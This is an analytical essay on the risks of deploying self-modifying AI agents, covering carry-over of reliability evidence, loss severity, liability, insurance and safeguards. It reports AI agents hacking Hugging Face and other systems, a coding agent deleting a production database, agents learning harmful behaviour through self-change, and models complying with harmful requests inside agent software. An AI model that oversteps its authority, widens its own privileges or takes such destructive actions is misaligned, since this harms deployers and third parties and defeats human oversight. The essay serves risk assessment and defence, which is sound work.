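Promoting an agent changes the conditions it works in, even if the agent stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so they could not convert a program's record in one environment into a record for another.

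For unauthorised actions, much of the difference lies in how often a task gives the agent an opportunity to overstep. Suppose an agent has completed 20,000 web-scraping tasks cleanly, and one in 1,000 gave it such an opportunity. The record then contains only 20 occasions when the agent could have overstepped and didn't, so the upper bound on its chance of overstepping when it can is about 14%. If one payment task in 50 gives it an opportunity, the agent could overstep as often as once in 360 payments. That is nearly twenty times the rate that 20,000 clean tasks seemed to rule out. Even this assumes that the agent would respond to a payment limit as it did to the limits it met while scraping.

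Developers start a new agent on web scraping because little can go wrong, but that also makes success at it weak evidence of restraint. It is better evidence of competence, since an agent that has scraped 20,000 pages can probably follow instructions and use its tools without crashing, which is useful to know before it handles money.

### People change too

The way employers treat interns is a good argument against discarding an agent's record every time it changes itself. Interns also learn, forget things and pick up bad habits, but employers don't restart their probation each time they learn something new.

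The comparison is weaker for what a change is likely to disturb. An intern who learns a new spreadsheet program does not normally forget that she should ask before guessing, but a self-building agent might. In an experiment in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), agents rewrote their own instructions as they worked through successive blocks of tasks. Some tasks lacked necessary information, so the agent should have asked for clarification. Before any training on these tasks, it guessed and called tools anyway in over 90% of them. Because the tools and subject matter looked the same from one block to the next, the model rewriting the instructions missed the change in what the tasks required and reversed an earlier policy. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) likewise found that changes made for new tasks eroded earlier abilities, whether the agent changed its workflow,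 skills, model or memory.

A manager also knows a lot about an intern that isn't in the intern's work record. People have long experience of how others behave when given more responsibility, and the intern knows that misusing a company card could get her fired. Littlewood and Strigini argue that anyone who wants strong assurance from a short test has to start with strong beliefs, and that those beliefs need a scientific basis. Experience provides something like that basis for interns, but nobody has comparable experience of self-building agents.

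### Small changes

Most changes an agent makes to itself are small, and adding a line about a supplier that bills in euros hardly makes it a new agent. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, give the best case for keeping most of the old evidence. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They think one could reasonably call this too "Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old evidence remains relevant, only a little less so, though it is hard to say how much less.

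The length of a change is a poor measure of its effect. In a case study from *SEAGym* (2026), an update to the software around a language model altered how one component constructed messages. The agent then solved only 6 of 80 tasks that earlier versions had trained on, and 66 of its runs ended in errors. Littlewood and Strigini called the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded" and knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

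A broken agent is easy to notice and makes no payments. The one-line note about skipping one supplier's usual checks would have left the invoice agent working normally until the £9,000 invoice arrived. A firm has better reason to rely on an agent's earlier record when the agent adds a fact about currencies than when it adds a rule about checks or permissions, even if both additions are the same length.

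### Rerunning the same tests

A firm could rerun a fixed set of tests after every change and treat the agent as the same one if the results match. This would catch a failure like the one in *SEAGym*, but it can miss a change in how the agent gets its results.

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a simulated agent that has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a nearby conveyor belt. Two possible self-changes get it there with the same score in the same number of steps, but one of the two routes displaces the sushi. If the test records only the score and the number of steps, any rule based on those results must accept both changes or reject both, however strict the pass mark. Similarly, a test that checks only whether the agent paid the right amount gives the same result whether or not the agent asked the manager first.

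Duan and colleagues address this by comparing behaviour directly. Their system searches for an alternative change with the same test results but visibly different behaviour, replays both from the same starting point, and uses a language model to judge whether the proposed change is the less safe one. In their simple simulated worlds, 30.39% of runs deteriorated at some point during ten rounds of self-change without this comparison, and 0.43% did with it. The comparison was less accurate on customer-service conversations, where a harmful change received a higher risk score than a harmless one about 83% of the time, compared with 94% in the simulated worlds.

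Fixed tests are also usually too few to replace a long record. By the rule of three, an agent that passes 200 out of 200 could still fail up to 1.5% of such cases. A change may also improve an agent's test results more than its actual work. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares each change with its previous version on the same tasks, and one change that raised its completion rate in small tests showed no such gain on tasks held in reserve. The paper used thousands of episodes for each version to measure another change, which raised completion from 41.6% to 45.2%. Unauthorised actions are much rarer than completed tasks, so a firm would need far more runs to detect a change in their rate.

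### The same model underneath

Successive versions of an agent usually run on the same language model, but they may still behave differently. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) made the same harmful requests to models on their own and inside five scientific agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct requests on its own. Inside three of the agents, it complied with 20%, 24% and 72%, and inside a fourth with 2%.

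A newer model, GPT-6-Luna, complied with direct requests no more often in any of the five agents than on its own. So a model can keep behaving safely when the software around it changes, but a firm can't assume it will. These agents also differ from one another much more than one new note changes an invoice agent. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested are closer to the invoice agent's case, and they became less safe even though the model stayed fixed.

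### How much evidence can carry over

None of these replies justifies keeping the whole record after a change, but throwing all of it away would waste useful evidence. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an old system's record supports when a new system takes its place. Let a be a failure rate that the old system very probably beats, and d the remaining doubt about that. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. Before anyone tests the new system, its expected failure rate in the worst case is

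1 − (c − d)(1 − a)

as long as c is greater than d. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Then a = 0.001, d = 0.01 and c = 0.9, and the worst case is 11%. The old record was excellent, but the 10% of doubt leaves room for a new system that fails every time.

Ten clean tests of the new system sharply reduce the worst case, to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1%, although it can never fall below the rate established for the old system. For a self-building agent, though, the ten tests should be tasks in which it could overstep. A version with a bad rule about permissions might handle ten ordinary invoices perfectly because none of them gave it an opportunity to do so.

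*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a self-driving car that has a clean record in winter and continues into summer. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter and 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails less than once in 10,000 driving scenarios. Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 about as well as 120 clean summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less support.

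Summer driving is presumably easier, whereas an agent that moves from web scraping to payments faces harder conditions. A firm would struggle to justify 90% confidence that its agent will do no worse with payments. The calculation also assumes that the car itself stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

Both calculations depend heavily on confidence that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues say that this confidence should reflect how often fixes have reduced reliability in similar circumstances. For a self-building agent, a firm would have to sample past self-changes of the same kind and test the agent before and after each one, on tasks that give it a chance to take unauthorised actions. The firm would need to measure what share of the changes made such actions more likely, and by how much.

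A formula from Littlewood and Strigini gives an idea of how many changes the sample needs. They use it for development methods, but it applies equally to a process that produces self-changes. If someone starts with no view about the process and then finds that n changes out of n were harmless, the probability that the next one is harmless is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If the next change resembles the earlier ones, it has about a 2.4% chance of being harmful after 40 harmless changes, and a 1% chance after 98.

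Some existing figures are much worse than that. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that 13.2% of updates were harmful with AutoEval, one of several self-improvement methods it covers, running on GPT-4, even though the agent got slightly better at its target tasks. At that rate, a firm could be at most about 87% confident that the next change was harmless. The figure covers all harmful updates, so the rate for unauthorised actions could be higher or lower.

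### A claim the record can support

Any claim based on a record should specify the agent's version, the kind of task and the period. For example, a firm might say that the version it saved on 1 March had processed 1,500 supplier invoices under £5,000 by the end of May, and that reviewers checked them all and found no unauthorised action. This puts the upper bound on that version's rate of unauthorised actions, for invoices like those, at 1 in 500. For an observer with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 75% chance that the next 500 invoices will also involve none. Whether that is good enough depends on the rate of unauthorised actions above which the agent is no longer worth the risk to the firm.

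Suppose that on 1 June the agent writes itself a tool for changing suppliers' bank details. The claim about the March version is still true, and the firm can go back to that version if it kept a copy. Part of the record still applies to the new version when it handles ordinary invoices, but the new version has no record of changing bank details.

A firm can still widen a self-building agent's authority in steps, as regulators do with aircraft, if it keeps each version unchanged long enough to build a record. It might collect the agent's proposed changes, approve and retest them together, and release a new version every three months. The agent would then keep making some mistakes for up to three months after learning how to avoid them.

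## How severe the losses can be, and which cannot be undone

How many unauthorised actions a firm can accept depends on how much harm each one does. An invoice agent that pays a genuine £6,200 invoice without asking does the firm no harm. But if the same agent emails the firm's customer list to a stranger, hundreds of people may be worse off, and restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't undo the disclosure.

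### What makes a loss severe

Severity has four dimensions: the amount of the loss, its reach, the time until someone detects the damage, and its reversibility. The amount is everything the action destroys plus any expense it causes, including staff time spent on repairs. The reach is who bears the loss, whether the deployer, its customers and suppliers, or people who never dealt with the deployer. Reversibility is the share of the damage that someone can undo.

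For an error that repeats until someone notices, the total loss L is roughly

L = a × t × (1 − r) + c

where a is the damage per day, t the number of days until someone stops it, r the share recovered and c the cost of investigation and repair. If an agent pays some invoices twice, at a cost of £400 a working day, and the bookkeeper notices after two days and gets 90% back, the firm loses £80 plus the repair cost. If she notices after 60 working days and suppliers return only half, the firm loses £12,000 plus a larger repair cost.

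Quick detection limits only damage that builds up. It doesn't help much when an agent deletes a database in seconds.

Some actions are harder to undo than others. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, gives deletions, payments, access changes and external communications as examples of irreversible actions in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. Nobody can make a leaked document secret again, but a bank can sometimes recall a payment, particularly on the first day, and a hosting company may still have a copy of a deleted file.

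### When a few events make up most of the total

A firm might estimate its yearly loss by multiplying the number of unauthorised actions by their average cost. This works well if most of them cost about the same. Suppose instead that 1,000 unauthorised actions, across many firms, cost the following invented amounts:

| Cost of each action | Number of actions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 990 | £49,500 |
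| £5,000 | 9 | £45,000 |
| £2,000,000 | 1 | £2,000,000 |

An unauthorised action costs about £2,095 on average, although no single action costs close to that, because one £2 million loss makes up 95% of the total. A firm that has logged 200 unauthorised actions has about an 82% chance of never having seen a loss that large, and without one the average is only about £95. The firm would need about 3,000 unauthorised actions to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and it would presumably have stopped using the agent by then.

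The added risk from self-change also depends on which actions it makes more common. If it makes only the £50 actions 35% more common, it adds about 350 unauthorised actions and £17,000 of losses, whereas if it makes only the £2 million event 35% more likely, it adds about a third of one action and £700,000. The experiments on misevolution measured how often agents did something harmful but not the financial loss in each case, so a deployer can't use them to predict which of these situations to expect.

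A firm with a short log can learn more about its largest possible loss by working out what the agent's access allows it to do. An agent that can pay out at most £5,000 a day cannot lose £2 million in a week through payments, whatever it learns. But if it can also read every customer's file, the payment limit does not cap the cost of a leak.

### The incidents of 2026

Incidents that became public in 2026 show how much losses can vary in their reach and in the time it takes to detect them, but they are less useful for estimating how much is lost.

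In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The company detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face later confirmed that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that draws on NBC News.

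The only sum of money linked to the damage came from the victim, Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported in late July that the company was asking for $100 million worth of computing power and that OpenAI had not agreed. This figure is weak evidence of what the intrusion cost because it is a demand in a dispute.

In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked what ITPro calls an Australian national healthcare database. The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems* mentions an Australian government statistics portal, which is probably the same target. The descriptions suggest very different losses, since a health database could contain patients' records, whereas a statistics portal might hold only totals that the government publishes anyway.

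India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed in October that AI agents had gained access to live systems at several Indian organisations during testing by their developers. The agents read confidential business records, including personal information. According to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, the organisations learned of it only because the AI companies came forward. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* adds that CERT-In did not disclose how many organisations or records were involved, or specify any financial losses. It is unclear whether anyone has told the people whose data the agents read.

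On 24 April a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that reservations and new sign-ups disappeared, and that some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the missing reservations covered three months and that the company recovered its data two days later.

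These reports describe the loss in terms of bookings and disruption, not money, so the financial cost of even this fairly simple case is unknown. A full estimate would include the two days of disruption at PocketOS and at every rental firm that used its software, and the business lost from any customers who left afterwards.

The recovery is also a reason to be cautious about calling a loss irreversible. Railway, the hosting company, acknowledged that a deletion of this kind took effect immediately with "no way to undo it", yet it recovered the data. Railway then changed its system so that users can reverse such deletions for 48 hours. The next customer with the same problem should therefore lose much less, even if its agent acts the same way.

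Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported loss of a finished season and months of work. If the original footage survived, editors could redo the work, but they could not recover the time already spent.

The public cases are not a random sample, so their average loss would be a poor guide to typical severity even if every loss had a monetary value. According to SGGP, California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. If so, about two-thirds of the incidents were not made public, and outsiders can't tell how serious those were.

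### What self-change adds to severity

As far as the public accounts show, none of these losses happened because an agent had changed itself. Developers were testing several of the agents, and the one at PocketOS was a coding assistant. An agent with the same model and access but no ability to change itself could have done the same damage. The incidents therefore show how much harm an agent can do when it oversteps, but they provide almost no evidence of how much harm self-modification adds.

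Self-change could still make losses more severe, most obviously by repeating a mistake more often. Suppose a frozen agent wrongly grants one £40 refund a week, while a self-building agent has learned to grant five a day. If nobody checks for six working weeks, the first loses £240 and the second loses £6,000. A tool that an agent writes for itself can also widen the effects of a mistake. For example, an agent that could only look up customers might gain the ability to email all of them.

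An agent can also learn from being corrected. Whether changing itself makes losses larger therefore depends heavily on how soon someone notices an error and whether the agent learns the right lesson.

### What the deployer has to pay

The company that deploys an agent is the natural first party to ask for payment. Evgeny Zaretskov of the software company SOFTSWISS points out in ITPro's article that this company chose the system, connected it to its own environment and "decided what authority to give it". It also bears its own losses unless someone else has agreed to cover them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent with the customer, so a firm can't assume that a vendor will pay just because it is large and solvent.

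Responsibility for losses to other people is harder to assign. A customer may have a contract to rely on, but a stranger usually has to show that the deployer did something wrong. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a British law firm's analysis of how insurance might respond, says that proving an agent has "gone rogue" is unlikely to be enough. The claimant would generally have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to what happened.

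Courts have only begun to consider such cases. At the end of September, a non-profit organisation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Specialists consulted by CNBC described it as the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for an incident that its systems caused on their own, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026). Hugging Face is not a party, and the suit seeks an order to stop further intrusions and change OpenAI's practices, so a victory would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face.

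California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later also sued. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. If courts accept this kind of argument, published research on misevolution may make it harder for a deployer to claim it could not have expected a self-building agent to learn harmful behaviour. But a firm that uses an invoice agent is in a very different position from a company that tests its models' hacking abilities, and neither case has settled what counts as reasonable care for the firm with the invoice agent.

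### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will make some compensation claims easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Courts can presume some of this when the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it.

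The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly covers products that keep learning. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must take into account any ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

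Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's release. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within their control. Under the recitals, a product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A vendor that hosts and updates a self-building agent would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that the agent was safe when sold and learned the dangerous behaviour later.

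Under the recitals, continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification. The modified product then counts as newly released on the day of the change. To qualify, a change has to alter the product's risks as well as something like its purpose or performance. A note about a supplier's currency would hardly qualify, but a tool that lets an invoice agent change bank details might. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after release, so a substantial modification made by the agent itself could restart that period.

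A deployer can count as a manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. It is less clear who has modified the product when an agent on the deployer's server rewrites itself. The vendor gave the agent that ability and the deployer left it switched on, so each could plausibly blame the other.

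The directive makes no difference to most business losses, though, because only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The following cases assume that the agent was defective.

| What the agent does | Does the directive provide compensation? |
|---|---|
| Sends €4,000 of the firm's money to a fraudster | No: the loss is purely financial and the victim is a company |
| Deletes a supplier's order records | No: the data have a professional use |
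| Reveals an employee's salary | Not for the privacy breach alone, though other laws may apply |
| Deletes a customer's family photographs | Yes, for the resulting losses, such as the cost of restoring them |
| Gives advice that injures a patient | Yes |

Nearly everything an invoice agent is likely to do wrong resembles the cases in the first three rows. Whether the firm can recover its own losses therefore depends on its contracts and insurance. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the result.

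The directive gives deployers that count as manufacturers a further reason to keep good logs. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the defendant does not comply. A firm that can't reconstruct how its agent changed may find it hard to rebut a claimant's account.

Not all national laws reflect the directive yet. Ireland had published no draft legislation by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Spain as being at an early stage in October. Italy has gone further than the directive in one respect. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September lets people harmed by an AI system claim directly against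 the liability insurer and presumes causation unless it is rebutted.

The European Parliament may revisit the matter, since its members were divided in October over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product, but Legal 500 expects the Commission's final report only in late 2027 (*Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

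### What insurers cover

The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. A firm with such a policy may have cover, but may have to argue for it after the loss.

Insurers are starting to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the American industry, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 2026 and is considering another exclusion for AI agents. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest of the current exclusions removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. It predicts similar exclusions in other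 kinds of policy. Stewarts warns against wording so broad that a claim fails if AI played any part in causing the loss.

Someone harmed by an agent may be better insured than the firm that ran it. Stewarts notes that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems, whether the intruder is a person or a program. The operator's cyber policy will not automatically cover harm its agent does to someone else. A policy for professional errors might, but generally only if someone alleges that the operator itself did something wrong.

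How an insurer counts events can matter as much as whether it covers them. Suppose a bad lesson leads an agent to make 20 wrong refunds of £400, losing £8,000 in total, and the policy requires the firm to pay the first £1,000 of the loss from each event. If the refunds count as one event, the insurer pays £7,000. If they count as 20, every refund falls below £1,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If the losses were much larger and the policy limited the payout per event, the firm would rather count them separately. Self-building agents make disputes over counting likely, because one change to an agent can cause many actions.

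Some insurers now sell explicit cover for agents. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy for incidents in which AI systems exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. It may cover misdirected transactions, which is close to what the deployer of an invoice agent needs. But the insurer will have to know what the agent was authorised to do, so a vague mandate could make a claim difficult.

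Large losses remain hard to insure. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. That is enough for most invoice agents, but small compared with what the largest AI companies might owe. Insurers often set the terms of AI policies by testing the system in simulations, but a test of one version of a self-building agent may be a poor guide to how a later version behaves.

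### The deployer's loss and everyone's loss

A deployer that counts only its own costs may underestimate how severe an unauthorised action is. Suppose an agent leaks the details of 2,000 customers. The firm spends £5,000 dealing with the leak, and each customer loses £20 worth of time changing passwords and checking accounts. The total loss is £45,000, of which the firm bears a ninth. If insurance pays £4,000 of the firm's bill, the firm bears only £1,000 directly, although its premium may rise later.

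The gap can change the decision. If self-change raises the yearly chance of such a leak by 10 percentage points, the firm's expected yearly costs rise by £500, ignoring insurance, while the combined expected costs to the firm and its customers rise by £4,500. An adaptability gain of £2,000 a year would then leave the firm £1,500 better off, but the firm and its customers together £2,500 worse off. This can happen without anyone in the firm being callous, because the customers' £40,000 loss never appears in its accounts.

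Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it does to others only if the victims discover the harm, identify the firm and win their claim. The Indian organisations did not know about the intrusions until the AI companies reported them. A firm also can't pay more than it has. If a firm with £200,000 causes £5 million of harm, at least £4.8 million falls on its victims, their insurers or the public. Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials already want the American government to provide a backstop for AI liability. This would pass part of the largest losses to taxpayers.

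For some actions, the firm's loss is larger than the overall loss. When an agent wrongly refunds £40, the firm loses £40 but the customer gains it, so the only overall loss is the time spent sorting it out. A firm therefore has more reason to guard against unwarranted refunds than against leaks, even if the leaks do far more damage overall.

### Why irreversibility counts beyond its expected cost

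If two losses are equally likely and would cost the same, but the firm could stop one of them halfway, that one is less serious because the firm can learn from the first half and avoid the rest. Two economics papers from 1974 made this idea precise. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that the decision should include the value of keeping the choice open while more information arrives, which they called quasi-option value. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible options too often.

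The following example applies their reasoning to a firm considering a self-building agent over two years. The agent would gain the firm £60,000 a year more than the best frozen agent. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden danger, which will cause a single irreversible loss of £1 million if the firm deploys it, whether for one year or two. The firm can deploy it now, or use the frozen agent for a year while testing the self-building one in isolation, where it earns nothing and can do no harm.

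| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 2 × 60 − 0.1 × 1,000 | 20 |
| Wait; the trial would reveal any danger | 0.9 × 60 | 54 |
| Wait; the trial can reveal nothing | Deploying in the second year gives 60 − 100 = −40, so the firm doesn't | 0 |

A trial that reliably reveals the danger is worth 54 on average. Deploying now is worth 20, which is still better than not deploying at all. With the trial, the firm gives up the first year's gain of 60, and the second year's too if the agent turns out to be dangerous, but it avoids the loss of 1,000. If the trial can't reveal anything, the firm gives up a year's gain for no benefit.

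To see the effect of irreversibility alone, suppose the hidden danger costs 500 in each year instead of 1,000 at once, and the firm can stop after the first year. If it never stopped, its expected loss over the two years would still be 100. But it will stop if it sees the damage, so deploying now is worth

60 − 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 60 = 64

This is better than waiting for the perfect trial, which is still worth 54. The average loss without stopping is the same in both versions, but the best choice differs because the firm can act on what it learns before all the damage is done.

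Real trials reveal some dangers and miss others. Let q be the probability that the trial reveals the danger if there is one. If the firm deploys in the second year whenever the trial finds nothing, waiting is worth

60 × (1 − 0.1q) − 100 × (1 − q) = 94q − 40

This exceeds 20 only if q, the share of such dangers that the trial catches, is above about 64%. If the trial catches half, the result is 7, so the firm would do better to deploy now. With a self-building agent, q may well be low, because a trial in the first year will not catch a danger that comes from a change in the second.

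A poor trial does not make immediate deployment safe, though. The value of 20 for deploying now assumes a 10% chance of the loss, and if the chance is above 12%, deploying now is worse than keeping the frozen agent. Nobody can currently estimate the added risk of self-change precisely enough to tell 10% from 12%.

Waiting also gives up some of the gain from self-change, and gives up more when that gain is larger. If self-change were worth 100 a year instead of 60, deploying now would yield 100, while a perfect trial would yield 90. The firm should then deploy now, provided it could survive the loss and had included all of it in its estimate.

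Firms often don't count the whole loss. If 700 of the 1,000 would fall on strangers who never recover anything, the firm counts an expected loss of only 30. Deploying now then appears to be worth 90, so even the perfect trial doesn't seem worth waiting for. Waiting is still the better choice once the strangers' losses are included.

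## What approval, testing and rollback achieve, and what they cost

Besides deploying a self-building agent now or waiting a year, a firm can deploy it with safeguards. Some safeguards restrict what the agent does, such as a limit on payments. Others restrict how it changes, such as a rule that a person must approve each new skill. A payment limit works the same way whichever version of the agent is running, and it would make a frozen agent safer too. An approval rule affects only the risk added by self-change, and it is more likely than a payment limit to reduce the gain in adaptability.

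| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it does not prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed permissions | Probability and severity | Misuse of access the agent needs | Delay when a new skill needs more access |
| Spending limits | Severity | Leaks, deletions, losses under the limit | Staff time on large payments |
| Approval of changes | Probability | Faults the reviewer misses | Reviewer's hours; good changes delayed or refused |
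| Retesting | Probability | Faults the tests do not cover | Computing costs; slower updates |
| Version records and rollback | Severity of repeated errors | Harm done before the rollback | Useful lessons learned since the restored version |

### Permissions the agent cannot widen

Fixed permissions block actions regardless of what an agent has learned. If the invoice agent's database account can only read supplier records, the agent cannot change a supplier's bank details.

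The firm has to attach the limit to the account rather than to a list of tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions it may take, from its autonomy in deciding when and how to act. The action-space depends mainly on the agent's tools, so a firm can control a frozen agent's action-space by choosing its tools. An agent that writes its own tools can extend that list, but every tool it writes still has to log in with an account, where the limit applies.

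In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommend that firms prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. They also recommend keeping logs where agents cannot write to them.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and the firm checks these permissions only once, at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity. A single check at launch is even less adequate for a self-building agent, because tools it adds later will use the same access. The agencies recommend checking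 permissions at each action.

*Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents*, the unreviewed draft survey, turns this into a general principle that an agent's ability to learn should not automatically expand its authority. The agent may propose wider permissions but should not grant them to itself. The draft supports this with an argument and no data, but the argument is sound, and a firm loses little by following the principle. Suppose the invoice agent works out that it could match invoices faster with access to delivery records, saving two hours a month. If a manager takes three days to grant access, the firm loses about 12 minutes of that saving. The loss becomes serious only if nobody answers such requests, or if the firm has good reasons to refuse them.

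Permissions cannot prevent an agent from misusing access it needs for its job. An agent that pays suppliers must be able to send money, so it can also send money to the wrong supplier.

### Spending limits

A spending limit caps how much money the agent can lose through access it needs. The payment software enforces the limit, so no note in the agent's memory can weaken it.

A single overall limit is usually too loose. The agent that learned to grant five wrongful £40 refunds a day cost the firm £6,000 over six working weeks, and a limit of £5,000 a day on all payments would not have stopped it. A separate limit of £80 a day on refunds would have held the loss to £2,400, and probably to much less, because the third refund on the first day would have gone to a member of staff. The cyber agencies recommend giving priority to reviewing cases where an agent reaches a limit.

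If 20 of the firm's 500 monthly invoices exceed the agent's limit and each takes a manager five minutes to approve, approvals take only 100 minutes a month. A frozen agent with the same limit would need the same approvals, so the time spent on them does not reduce the gain from adaptability.

Limits are most useful where the language model's own caution is weakest. Shao and colleagues tested models with misleading histories and found large differences between fields. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the history in all ten customer-service cases but in none of the ten financial ones. GPT-5 followed it in eight of the customer-service cases and none of the financial ones. In one financial case, a user wanted to steal from a grandmother's retirement account, and Claude refused even though the history favoured risky investments. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger the model's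 safety training. An unwarranted refund doesn't look like a crime, so the vendor's safety training gives a firm little protection against it.

### Telling the agent to be careful

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent, the coding agent that stores strategies from past work, to treat its memories as references and make its own decision in each case. They measured the effect on its responses to requests for malicious programs and, separately, on its work on 50 ordinary software repairs.

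| SE-Agent | Repairs completed | Malicious requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| No stored strategies | 46% | 0.6% |
| Stored strategies | 60% | 20.6% |
| Stored strategies, with the instruction | 60% | 13.1% |

The instruction removed a little over a third of the added harm, and the agent kept its whole gain of 14 percentage points. Few safeguards have been tested for their effects on both harm and performance. The result is encouraging but based on small numbers. The improvement amounts to 12 of the test's 160 malicious requests, and with only 50 repairs, the instruction could have prevented a few successes without the test showing it.

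With the same kind of instruction, agents followed misleading histories in 51.4% of cases, down from 71.8%. An agent that follows a bad precedent about half the time is still not safe, although these histories were written to mislead.

Warnings about outside tools had a much larger effect. When Shao and colleagues told agents to refuse a software project if they found it unsafe, the share of malicious projects rejected rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rose noticeably less for an older Qwen model. Shao and colleagues think the stronger models could already recognise malicious code but did not look for it until prompted.

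Even when warned, Qwen3-235B accepted about 115 of the 371 malicious projects. The test contained no safe projects, so it didn't measure how many useful tools a suspicious agent would reject. Suppose a firm's warned agent reviews 1,000 projects, one of which is malicious, and wrongly rejects 20% of the safe ones. The firm would lose about 200 useful tools in exchange for a 69% chance of stopping the malicious one. If the agent wrongly rejected only 1%, the firm would lose about ten.

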